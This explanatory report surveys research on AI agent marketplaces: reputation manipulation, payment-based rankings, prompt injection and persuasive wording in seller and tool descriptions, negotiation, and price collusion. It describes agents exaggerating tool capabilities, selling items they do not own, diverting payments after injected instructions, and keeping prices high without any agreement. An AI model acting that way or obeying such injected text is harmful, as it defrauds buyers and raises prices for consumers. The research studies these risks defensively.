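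Buyers see up to five listings at a time, each with a price, a description and the seller's reputation. After a purchase, the buyer can vote for or against the seller, whose reputation is the share of favourable votes among its last ten. When the reputation of one of the principal's sellers falls below 0.3, the principal retires that seller and opens a new one, which starts at 0.8. The principal therefore loses very little reputation in the long run by cheating.

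When 3 of the 12 sellers were dishonest, the principal controlling them took less than 5 percent of the market's revenue, whether the buyers ran on Gemini, Claude Sonnet or GPT. When 9 were dishonest, it took 10 to 17 percent. That is far below its three-quarters share of the sellers, so the buyers avoided most of the fraud. But trade also fell, from about 10 bids per step to 6. Karten and colleagues attribute the fall to buyers rejecting suspicious listings. The drop in honest sellers from 9 to 3 probably contributed too.

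The buyers did not make full use of the reputations, even though honest sellers kept nearly perfect scores and dishonest ones dropped to between 0.4 and 0.5. Karten and colleagues therefore wrote a prompt called the "Skeptical Guardian", which tells buyers to compare each price with the normal range for the claimed quality and to consider the seller's reputation and their own past purchases. With 6 dishonest sellers and Gemini buyers, the prompt cut the principal's share of revenue by about 30 percent without much effect on trade. Buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even.

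These results come from only three runs per setting, and the published comparison for the prompt covers only that one combination. Karten and colleagues also trained a small model to spot the fraud, which raised its detection rate from 88 to 92 percent. The attack in these tests was fairly limited, though, because the principal invented sellers but no buyers, so every vote came from a real customer.

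### Ratings for a quarter of a cent

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines public registries where fake customers are easy to create. The registries follow a standard called ERC-8004, which lets anyone register an agent on a blockchain and lets other wallets rate it. By mid-May 2026, they held 173,473 agents on three blockchains. Only 3 to 15 percent, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description that listed a service.

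The registry stops an agent's owner and operators from rating it, but an owner can simply use a new wallet. On Base, the cheapest of the three blockchains, the median network fee for a rating was $0.0027. If ratings run from 0 to 100 and the score is their average, the number of perfect ratings an attacker needs is

ratings needed = existing ratings × (target − current average) ÷ (100 − target),

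rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 88 needs 4 × 2 ÷ 10 = 0.8, so a single perfect rating lifts it above 90. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent also needed only one. This is the origin of the claim that shifting a median reputation costs $0.0027.

They also point out that the median agent on Base had received 70 cents in payments, 259 times the cost of the attack. That ratio doesn't show how profitable an attack would be, because the 70 cents is past income and nobody measured how many customers a better rating attracts.

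Coordinated ratings appear to be common. Xiong and colleagues traced the wallets that had first funded each reviewer and flagged reviewers who shared a funding source. On Base, they flagged 90.6 percent of reviewers, and 86.8 percent of rated agents had ratings only from flagged reviewers. Shared funding doesn't prove fraud, because a company that manages wallets for many customers may fund them all from one account, as Ling and colleagues note. But fewer than 2 percent of the ratings on any of the three blockchains came with evidence of a payment or a task, so buyers have little other evidence of whether a rating is genuine.

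Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average rating with the median, which an attacker can control only by supplying about half the ratings. That is still cheap when ratings are scarce. Agents on Base average 4.3 ratings each, and five fake ones would cost about 1.4 cents. They also recommend requiring proof of payment with each rating. This would make smearing a competitor harder, because the attacker would have to buy from the competitor first. It would do less to stop sellers from praising themselves, since a seller can pay itself through fake customers and keep the money.

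### Payments as evidence of trust

The payment protocol x402 creates a public record of such purchases. It is named after an old web status code, 402 ("Payment Required"), which a server sends along with its price. After the agent signs the payment, an intermediary called a facilitator submits it to a blockchain. Most payments use the stablecoin USDC, a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar.

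*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) collected 66.1 million x402 payments made between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The payments totalled $6.1 million, with a median of 1 cent, and linked 162,882 buyers to 50,390 sellers. If agents could infer a seller's quality from these records, nobody would need to write reviews.

A count of payments is a useless measure of popularity. Ling and colleagues describe a group of 337 linked wallets that sent 31.6 million payments to one recipient. About 98 percent of the money returned to the wallet that had funded the group, which left a net cost of $6,917, or about a fiftieth of a cent per payment. They make no claim about the operator's motives, and the payments could be a platform's internal bookkeeping. Either way, the recipient would look very popular, like the two programs that paid each other for worthless services.

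Ramji and colleagues cite the $0.0027 figure as evidence against rankings based on payments, although it is the fee for a rating. Their own analysis gives better evidence. They estimate the average network fee for an x402 payment at 1.7 cents and show how an attacker could beat three simple rankings by paying little more than fees:

- If the ranking counts customers, the attacker creates 1,000 wallets and has each of them pay its service. The payments come back, so the attack costs about $17.
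- If the ranking counts only customers who share a seller with the buyer, each fake wallet also makes a tiny payment to that seller. The attack now costs two fees per wallet.
- If the ranking adds up what those shared customers spent, one fake wallet is enough. It makes a tiny payment to the shared seller and a huge one to the attacker's own service.

### How Anduin limits fake customers

Anduin gives each buyer its own ranking, in which trust can pass only through sellers that the buyer already pays. Suppose a support agent has paid a data seller $4 and now needs a search service. Two other customers of the data seller have both used one particular search service. The first paid $8 to the data seller and $8 to the search service, and the second paid $1 to each.

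Anduin treats these payments like pipes of different widths and calculates how much trust can flow from the support agent to the search service. The calculation has three versions. The strict version caps the total at the $4 that the support agent itself spent, so the search service scores 4. The separate version applies that cap to each of the other customers individually, which gives 4 + 1 = 5. The pooled version multiplies the $4 by the number of customers who used both sellers, giving a cap of $8, which they share. The first customer's payments are large enough to use all of it, so the score is 8.

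A fraudulent search service could create a thousand wallets and have each one pay it $100, but its score would stay at zero because none of the wallets has paid the data seller. To beat a score of 8, its wallets must pay the data seller more than $8 in total, and the service does not get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that, in all three versions, a fraudulent seller's score cannot exceed what the attacker spends at sellers the buyer knows, however many wallets the attacker creates.

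They tested the rankings on payments up to 21 June 2026 and checked which new seller each buyer paid first in the following 30 days. The test could include only 813 of the 136,646 buyers, because most never paid again and few of the others tried a new seller with at least two customers. The table shows how often each ranking put the right seller first, and how much an attacker would have to spend to reach a given position for all 813 buyers.

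| Ranking | Right first choice | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall use | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Spending by shared customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, strict | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, separate | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Anduin, pooled | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Ramji and colleagues emphasise that Anduin's first choice was right for 23.6 percent of buyers, against 3.7 percent for ranking by overall use, and that an attack on Anduin would cost 20 percent of the buyers' total spending, against 0.9 percent for ranking by shared customers. These comparisons use different competitors, and the 23.6 and 20 percent figures come from slightly different ways of weighting payments. Ranking by shared customers was almost as accurate as Anduin, so Anduin's main advantage is that it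 costs 23 times as much to manipulate.

Even so, first place costs only about $10 per buyer, and a place in the top 25 costs 1.3 percent of the buyers' spending. The largest buyer spent $12,612 in 90 days, and an attacker could reach the top of its list for $291. The attacker would make a profit if that buyer then sent 3 percent of its spending to the fraudulent seller. The calculation counts everything the attacker pays to honest sellers as a loss, so it overstates the cost for an attacker that needs their data anyway.

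Another limitation is that the accuracy figures measure whether Anduin predicted a buyer's next purchase, not whether the purchase was any good. Recommending a seller that fooled many buyers would count as correct. Ramji and colleagues removed payments from wallets to themselves, but they describe no filter for groups of linked wallets like those Ling and colleagues found. Some of the purchases Anduin predicted may therefore have come from scripts moving one owner's money between wallets.

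All four authors did the work at Circle, which issues USDC. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) describes USDC as the default currency in x402's reference design, so Circle stands to benefit if payment records become a standard form of reputation. Anyone can check the proofs, but Circle's researchers chose the competing rankings and the test.

### If a known seller is dishonest

The proofs assume that the attacker controls none of the sellers that the buyer already pays. If the attacker owns the data seller in the example, it can create three wallets that each pay $4 to the data seller and $4 to the fraudulent search service. The search service would then score 12 in the separate and pooled versions and overtake the honest one. All the money stays with the attacker, so the attack costs only six network fees, or about 10 cents. The strict version would still cap the score at 4, but it is much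 less accurate, and it gave several sellers the same score for 78 percent of buyers.

An attacker could gain a good reputation by running an honest service for a while or by buying one that already has customers. The attacker would then have to decide whether that reputation is worth more for earning honest income or for committing fraud.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) analyses a simpler form of that decision, in which a seller can steal from its customers once and start again. In the model, a seller's reputation depends on how good its record is and how much evidence supports that record. A better reputation brings in more business. An honest seller earns a fee on that business, while a dishonest one steals part of it and then has to rebuild its reputation.

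Suppose a seller handles $100 of business per period and earns a 6 percent fee, but could steal 70 percent by cheating. It values $1 in the next period at 90 cents today, which is a discount factor of 0.9. Its honest income from now on is therefore worth 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = $60 today. Cheating would bring in $70, but starting again under a new identity would cost $50. If we assume for simplicity that the new identity earns almost nothing, cheating is worth only about $20, so the seller stays honest.

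A more reputable seller handles $1,000 per period. Its honest income is worth $600, but cheating is now worth $700 − $50 = $650, so it cheats. Its better reputation has made it less trustworthy because the amount it can steal has grown faster than the value of its future fees.

Gatta and colleagues show that when reputations change slowly and sellers post no deposit, temptation grows with reputation if

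share that a cheat can steal × (1 − discount factor) > fee.

In the example, 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, which is just above the fee of 0.06. With a discount factor of 0.95, the product falls to 0.035, and a better reputation then makes honesty more attractive. Paying in small instalments also helps, because it reduces the share that a seller can steal at once.

Cheating is also more tempting if a seller can keep its name and part of its good record afterward, as it could on a site where one terrible review has little effect among thousands of good ones. In the numerical results, cheating was generally profitable in fewer situations when sellers had to start again with no record.

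The model is theoretical, and Gatta and colleagues did not estimate its numbers from a real market. It also leaves out fake ratings, and a seller that can buy a new reputation for a few cents has even less reason to protect its old one.

### Deposits, credentials and curated lists

A deposit gives the seller something to lose besides its name. Suppose the seller with $1,000 of business must deposit 20 percent of that, or $200, and loses the deposit if it cheats. Cheating is now worth $700 − $200 − $50 = $450. If tying up the $200 costs the seller 3 percent per period, its honest income falls from $60 to $54 per period. That income is worth $540 in total, which is more than the gain from cheating, so the seller stays honest. However, the deposit costs it a tenth of its income.

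Gatta and colleagues find that larger deposits also lead honest sellers to put in less effort, because each extra customer brings in less profit. They recommend setting the deposit no higher than needed to prevent cheating. Somebody has to judge whether a seller cheated before taking its deposit. Ramji and colleagues note that the minimum charge for such a judgement can be around $1, a hundred times the typical x402 payment.

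Credentials tie an agent to a verified person or company and so limit how many names one party can use. For reviewers, Xiong and colleagues suggest a similar measure that caps the influence of each principal instead of each wallet. Where reviewers have no credentials, the registry could group wallets by who funded them, although this would also merge the honest customers of a shared wallet service. Credentials require everyone to trust the organisation that issues them and every newcomer to apply to it. They also don't measure quality, so a verified seller can still do bad work.

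A curated list lets buyers rely on somebody else's checks. Ramji and colleagues give the example of the Bazaar, Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services. Ling and colleagues found that its 25,163 listings for Base led to only 811 different recipients. Two addresses accounted for 77 percent of the listings and had earned about $2,234 between them. When Ling and colleagues contacted the 910 servers behind the listings, only 474 responded with a valid request for payment. Closer vetting would remove many of these entries, but it would take more work as the market grew and give one company more control over who can sell.

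Anduin still needs such lists. It cannot rank anything for a buyer that has never paid anyone, so Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a list of approved sellers. The list is a valuable target because an attacker that gets one useful, inexpensive service onto it can become a known seller to many new buyers at once. Anduin's guarantee does not cover a buyer whose known sellers include the attacker.

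## Steering the agent that does the buying

A seller with a real name, honest ratings and a place on a curated list can still influence buyers through its description of itself. An ordinary auction prevents this because its clearing rule uses only numbers. If two sellers offer the same processor-hour for $5 and $6, the $5 offer ranks first however the sellers describe their offers. A buyer that runs on a language model also reads the descriptions, and these can change its choice even when price and quality stay the same.

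Some markets for AI work don't require anyone to read sellers' claims about themselves. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) analyses one in which agents bid for each prompt and earn a reward based on the quality of their response. This requires a way to score every response. Without one, the buying agent has to search for sellers, draw up a shortlist, compare offers, negotiate and commit the money, and it can be steered at every step.

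### A simulated market with agents on both sides

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), nearly all at Microsoft, simulated a market where assistant agents shopped for customers and service agents answered for businesses. The businesses were invented Mexican restaurants in one version and invented contractors in the other. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking. The assistant searched a catalogue, exchanged messages with businesses, received priced proposals and paid for one. The larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

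An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order was worth nothing. For example, if a meal costs $10 on average, a customer who pays $9 for it gains $11 if the required parking is available and loses $9 if it isn't.

The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and smaller open models. When the marketplace gave each assistant the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. All the models did worse when they had to search for themselves.

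Lengthening the list of search results from 3 to 100 also cut customers' total gains, by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65 percent with Sonnet 4. Most assistants contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses did not lead to better choices.

The researchers then added manipulative text to some businesses' descriptions. They tried fake credentials, invented reviews, false warnings about competitors, and prompt injection, which is text disguised as instructions to the model that reads it. Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although a strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, prompt injection often diverted every payment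 to the manipulative business, and ordinary persuasion also won that business extra payments.

Every model strongly tended to accept the first proposal it received. Assistants chose the first proposal 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely chose the third, which Bansal and colleagues describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that responded fastest. The bias was mildest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, choosing the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent. Sonnet 4.5, which best resisted manipulation, took the first proposal every time in some conditions.

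With buyers like these, a business may gain more from replying a second sooner than from improving its service. But the selection rates don't show how much customers lost, because the first proposal may also have been the best.

The order of search results affected the stronger models much less, and they chose each of three identical businesses about equally often. Later studies of newer models find that list order can still affect the choice when the buyer has little other information. But those studies show the buyer all the options at once, so they don't test whether a newer model would wait for a second proposal.

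### Search and shortlist: descriptions of tools

Agents that use outside software often find it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The model receives each tool's name, description and required inputs, all written by the tool's developer.

*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with two copies of the same tool, one of which had an edited description. GPT-4.1 used the edited copy 7.5 times as often as the other when the edit added a sentence praising the tool and urging the model to use it. Combining several edits raised the ratio above 11. When the edit instead claimed that the tool was actively maintained, the ratio was 4.3 for GPT-4.1 but only 1.8 for the small model Qwen2.5-7B.

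The researchers tested each pair in both orders because position also had a large effect. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80 percent of cases and the second in 14 percent. Both copies did the same job, so steering did not harm the buyers in this test.

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured what buyers lose when the tools differ. They tested in advance which of 360 questions each of ten real Amazon data-collection tools and ten Instagram ones could answer. The best Amazon tool could answer 92 percent, and four others could answer none. The buyers, which ran on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, saw only descriptions of up to 300 characters. Each tool had a seller agent that could rewrite its description before each of 19 rounds. The seller's only goal was to get the tool chosen more often, and its instructions did not mention honesty.

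Sellers running on all five models tested came to exaggerate what their tools could do, though only mildly with four of the models. Buyers' success rate never ended more than seven percentage points below its starting level, and it often rose, because more detailed descriptions also helped buyers identify the useful tools.

With the fifth model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied the most popular descriptions until they all looked alike. Buyers then chose the first tool listed 61 to 79 percent of the time. The buyers' success rate on Amazon fell from 89 percent to about 30 percent, close to the 28 percent expected from random choice. The best Amazon tool's share of the choices fell from about 63 to 11 percent.

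Mild exaggeration could also hurt a good seller. When the Amazon sellers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 ended up choosing the best tool 90 percent of the time, but GPT-5.6 Sol, as a buyer, ended up choosing it only 8 percent of the time.

These buyers saw no ratings, prices or usage counts, so the collapse might be less severe in a real store. Adding one sentence that told the Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools returned made their exaggeration mild. But a seller's principal writes its instructions and may not want to include that sentence.

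### Comparison: what a sentence is worth

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured in money how much a seller's wording affects a model's choice between products. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price premium at that point is the sentence's price-equivalent. For example, a strong claim of popularity had a price-equivalent of 12.9 percent for GPT-4o, or about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones.

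| Sentence added to a headphone description | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral fact | 2.0% | None |
| Few left in stock | 1.6% | None |
| Strong popularity claim | 12.9% | 1.8% |
| Very strong popularity claim | 21.4% | 8.0% |
| Expert endorsement | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Return rate stated as the share of buyers who keep the product | 22.3% | 7.6% |

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the neutral fact almost as often as the one with the strong popularity claim. Counting choices alone would therefore miss the sixfold difference in value between the fact and the claim. Claude Sonnet's low figures partly reflect its strong reaction to price, since it also favored endorsed products when prices were equal.

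Some of these effects may be reasonable, because a true endorsement tells the buyer something about quality. The effect in the last row is harder to defend, because the two sentences contained the same information. The competing product's description gave the same return rate, but expressed it as the share of buyers who send the product back.

*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) uses a different method and estimates that a claim of authority has about the same effect as a 15 percent price cut, and a claim of popularity about the same as a 7 percent cut. The effect of authority again differed widely between models.

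The choice of model also affects what an agent buys, even when sellers write no persuasive text. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels, each shown as a card with the same ten fields. Five of the weaker models picked the first hotel 88 to 100 percent of the time. Most of the others responded to price and quality but weighed them very differently. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4's bookings averaged $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini's averaged $393.

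These preferences varied even between versions of one model. At a typical room price of $250, one extra point on a ten-point review scale was worth $107 to GPT-5.4 and $500 to the smallest version, GPT-5.4 Nano. A company that switches to a smaller model to save on computing may therefore spend more on hotels.

### Negotiation: Project Deal

Opening offers can influence the final price. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that in simulated camera sales, sellers who opened at $550 generally got more than those who opened at $520, and buyers paid less when they made the first offer. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that the first offer in a market also influenced agents on the opposite side, although they did not need to match or beat it.

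Selling agents can also fixate on an early offer. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), three buyers opened with bids between $9 and $10.50. An untrained seller pursued only the highest bidder, whose budget was about $25, and never found out that another buyer could pay $40. After training, the seller began by offering its list price to all three buyers.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how AI agents negotiate for real people over real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee got a $100 budget. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting them. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

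Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, including the one that counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. They didn't know which model they had.

People represented by Haiku completed about two fewer deals on average than people represented by Opus. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price in the market was $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale.

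The participants did not seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Project Deal was a small trial among colleagues, and nobody had to go through with a deal made by Haiku, because the only market whose deals were carried out used Opus alone. People might look more closely at a bad deal if they had to pay for it. But they might notice fewer bad deals in ordinary use, because most customers would see the results of only one market, and Project Deal showed participants all four.

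### Commitment: promises checked against records

A good price doesn't help a buyer if the seller doesn't have the goods. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' claims and promises with records of who owned each item, its condition and which buyers had already been promised it.

Each simulated market had 100 agents trading second-hand goods, with items and prices taken from eBay data. After 30 simulated days, one of five models took control of 20 of the agents for another week. The ordinary instructions told agents to list only items they owned and to describe them truthfully. The model received these instructions alone, with sales targets and deadlines, or with instructions to exploit other traders.

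Even under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. They made 71 such attempts, rising to 107 with deadlines. The marketplace made this mistake easy because it did not reserve an item once the seller had accepted an offer. Automatic reservations could prevent much of it without a better model.

When agents were instructed to exploit others, the share of sellers' deals completed despite a missing item or an overstated condition rose from 15 to 33 percent. GPT-5.4's share rose from 14 to 55 percent, while GPT-5.5's rose only from 13 to 16 percent. Average weekly earnings per agent rose from $20 to $33, mostly from selling items the sellers had never owned. But the marketplace's overall completion rate fell only from 86 to 83 percent, so an operator that watched only that figure would have missed most of the fraud.

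Wang and colleagues then recalculated the results, assuming that every buyer who inspected an item would spot these problems and refuse it. Earnings were $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under instructions to exploit others, so cheating brought almost no gain. The assumption is optimistic, because real buyers overlook defects and buyers of shipped goods in the simulation could not inspect them before confirming.

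An attacker can also interfere with the payment itself. Louck tested eight models on service descriptions that contained hidden instructions, including instructions to redirect a payment. The attacks almost always worked on GPT-4o mini and worked 68 percent of the time on GPT-4o, but they never worked on Claude 3 Haiku, even though it is also a small model.

### What the defences give up

Marketplaces can replace free text with structured offers that have fixed fields for price, delivery time and features. An ordinary program can then filter and rank the offers without reading sales talk. But someone has to choose the fields in advance and check that the entries are true. Services with unusual advantages may also not fit the form. Bansal and colleagues see the ability to ask about such options as one of the main benefits of agents talking to each other.

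Putting product information into structured fields does not help much if a language model reads persuasive text in those fields. Buecheler and colleagues tested Jev, a model that outputs the probability of each choice instead of text. When they gave it the same products as structured data, a strong popularity claim influenced its choices as much as a 10.8 percent price difference, up from 2.0 percent. The hotel tests also show that removing the sales talk leaves the model's own preferences in place.

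Randomising the order of a list stops sellers from profiting by getting to the top, but it also discards any useful ranking and doesn't improve the buyer's choice. Tang and colleagues shuffled the tools for every question, so buyers who took the first one were choosing at random. A marketplace could counter buyers' tendency to accept the first offer by holding all proposals until a deadline and showing them together. Urgent buyers would then have to wait, and sellers would lose the reward for being faster.

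Independent checks deal with false claims more directly. Tang and colleagues suggest that marketplaces show each tool's past outputs beside its description, though they did not test this. A new tool would have no past outputs, so somebody would have to pay for trial runs or buyers would have to use it without that evidence.

Scanning tool descriptions takes fewer resources but misses many attacks. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) tests a scanner that looks for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length when a tool is registered. The scanner rejected 20 of 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 honest descriptions. At that rate, scanning 1,000 honest tools would produce about 72 false alarms to review. Only the search for instruction-like phrases caught anything, so the scanner would probably miss a seller that lists features its tool doesn't have.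 The paper also recommends storing a digital fingerprint of each description to reveal whether a seller changed it after approval.

Spending limits cap the loss from a bad choice but don't improve the choice. Under a limit of $400 a night, an agent could pay either GPT-5.4's average of $247 or Phi-4 Mini's $393. A limit of $250 would block the more expensive booking, but it would also block a better hotel that the principal might have been happy to pay for.

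Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed to show what a principal authorised, using separate signed records for the intended purchase, the cart's contents and the payment. However, Louck found 14 weaknesses in version 0.2.0. A valid signature also does not show that the agent chose well.

A principal can also insist on approving purchases. Mao and colleagues describe arrangements ranging from agents that only give advice, to agents that need approval for exceptions, to agents that handle every transaction alone. Approving purchases takes time that the agent was supposed to save. It also works only if the person can recognise a bad deal, and Project Deal's participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

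## Collusion among agents that bid or set prices

A buying agent that ignores all sales talk will still overpay if every seller charges the same high price. Sellers can agree on such a price, but they may also keep prices high without an agreement if each learns that the others will respond to a price cut with cuts of their own.

### Why undercutting can stop paying

Suppose two companies sell processor time and set their prices once a day. Each makes $6 a day if both charge the competitive price and $10 if both charge a higher one. A company that undercuts the higher price makes $15 that day, and the other makes $2.

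Undercutting earns a company $15 on the first day, compared with $10 for keeping the high price. But if the other company responds by charging the competitive price from then on, the first company makes only $6 on every later day. If it values $1 tomorrow at 90 cents today, keeping the high price is worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = $100, while undercutting is worth 15 + 0.9 × 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = $69. A less patient company that values $1 tomorrow at only 50 cents would undercut, because undercutting would be worth $21 and keeping the high price $20.

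Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, calculate how patient both companies must be for the high price to last:

minimum discount factor = (undercutting profit − high-price profit) ÷ (undercutting profit − competitive profit).

In the example, this minimum is 5 ÷ 9, or about 0.56. The companies also have to notice each other's price cuts. If each notices only a quarter of them, the minimum rises to 5 ÷ (5 + 0.25 × 4), or about 0.83. Economists call it tacit collusion when companies keep prices high in this way without an agreement.

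High prices can also arise without collusion. Suppose both companies charge twice their costs because the rule is convenient, and neither looks at the other's prices. Customers pay as much as they would under collusion, but a company that undercuts now makes $15 every day, because nobody responds. The first competitor to notice this would end the high prices. Most experiments measure only prices or profits, so they can't distinguish a convenient rule from the threat of retaliation.

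### From simple learning programs to language models

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2020) let simple programs set prices by Q-learning, a method in which a program tries many actions and keeps a running estimate of how much profit each one brings in each situation. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response.

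Later researchers reused this market. Each unit costs $1 to supply, and customers tend to buy the cheaper of two similar products, though they don't all switch. The competitive price is about $1.47, and the sellers' joint profit is highest at about $1.92, the monopoly price. A common score is

collusion score = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under competition and 1 when the sellers earn as much as a monopolist.

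Whether prices stay high depends on how the programs learn. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven standard learning algorithms in a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, prices had reached the competitive level in 20 of the 21 pairings that did not include an algorithm called UCB. When UCB played against itself, prices stayed near the highest one allowed, even though UCB learns only from its own profits, not its rival's prices.

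Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz studied bidders instead of sellers in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022). Their Q-learning bidders settled on low bids in first-price auctions but not in second-price auctions. Bidders in a first-price auction have an incentive to bid only slightly more than a rival, which helped the programs drift back to low bids after experimenting. Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won made first-price auctions more competitive.

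In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put language models in Calvano's market and report high prices under several wordings of the prompt. The agents wrote about avoiding price wars, and their prices tended to follow their rivals' previous prices. As Tran and Yu point out in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), following a rival's price is weak evidence of a threat to punish price cuts, because a seller that cares only about today's profit also lowers its price somewhat when its rival does.

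### What makes high prices more likely

Keppo and colleagues tested which differences between agents stop them from keeping prices high. Most of their agents ran on an open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, in Calvano's market. The prompt set each agent's patience, with a discount factor of 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for impatient ones. The agents saw their own results and usually their rivals' past prices, but not the demand formula. The researchers ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run.

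| Agents in the market | Average price | Rise over $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | $1.47 | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, but only one sees its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
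| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

The impatient pair is a useful control because it shows that the model could find the competitive price. The results fit the theory, since prices were lower when one agent had no reason to care about the future or could not see price cuts.

The last three percentages are misleading, however. Keppo and colleagues compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Under the same demand formula, the competitive price is about $1.37 with three sellers, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. Measured against these figures, the agents' prices were about 46, 23 and 15 percent too high. Adding a fourth and a fifth seller still helped customers, but it did not bring prices close to the competitive level. (With five sellers, prices never settled, and the $1.51 is the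 average of the lowest prices in the final round.)

In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) ran a similar market for 300 rounds with nine models. With two sellers, the collusion score was 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.56 for GPT-5 and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 4.5. With three sellers, the scores fell to 0.36, 0.27 and 0.19. The three-seller figures come from only six runs per model, and Sonnet's score varied widely from run to run.

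Five of the six open models that Lee and Park tested had negative scores with two sellers, meaning they earned less than competitive sellers would. Lee and Park interpret this as destructive price competition, but sellers can also earn less by setting prices so high that they drive customers away. Tran and Yu found that the small model Qwen3-8B earned less than a competitive seller while charging well above the monopoly price.

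The software around a model can matter as much as the model. In Bichler and colleagues' winner-takes-all market, agents kept prices high when they chose a single price every round after reading the full price history, including their rivals' prices. Prices moved towards the competitive level when all the agents instead saw only summaries of their own profits and chose a mix of prices every 25 rounds. The two designs differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters most.

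When the two agents had different designs, one would hold its price high while the other learned to charge just below it and took most of the customers. The first agent sometimes cut its price briefly to make some sales, then raised it again. Both agents could keep their prices above cost even though prices never settled, so a test that looks for stable prices could miss this pattern.

Shared instructions can also make coordination more stable. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) gave two pricing agents the same strategy notes and had another language model revise the notes after each set of simulated markets. That model's instructions forbade it to use the notes to pass secret information. Over three revisions, the notes came to recommend keeping price gaps stable, avoiding ties and working out the market's limits.

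The agents already charged high prices without the notes, and the notes did not significantly change their total profit. But profits became more even, and by the third revision each agent's profit was significantly closer to its monopoly level. The strategies also worked in markets that the revising model had not seen. Both agents used the same notes, which is itself a strong form of coordination. A software supplier could unintentionally have this effect by refining one set of pricing instructions for several competing customers.

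Some evidence from real markets suggests that similar software contributes to collusion. According to Keppo and colleagues, Assad and colleagues (2024) found that pricing software raised profit margins at German petrol stations only where all the local competitors had adopted it. But buying models from different companies may not prevent coordination. Pairs of different-sized models still reached high prices, and pairs from different companies divided markets about as readily as pairs of identical models in an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*.

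### Price agreements between vending machines

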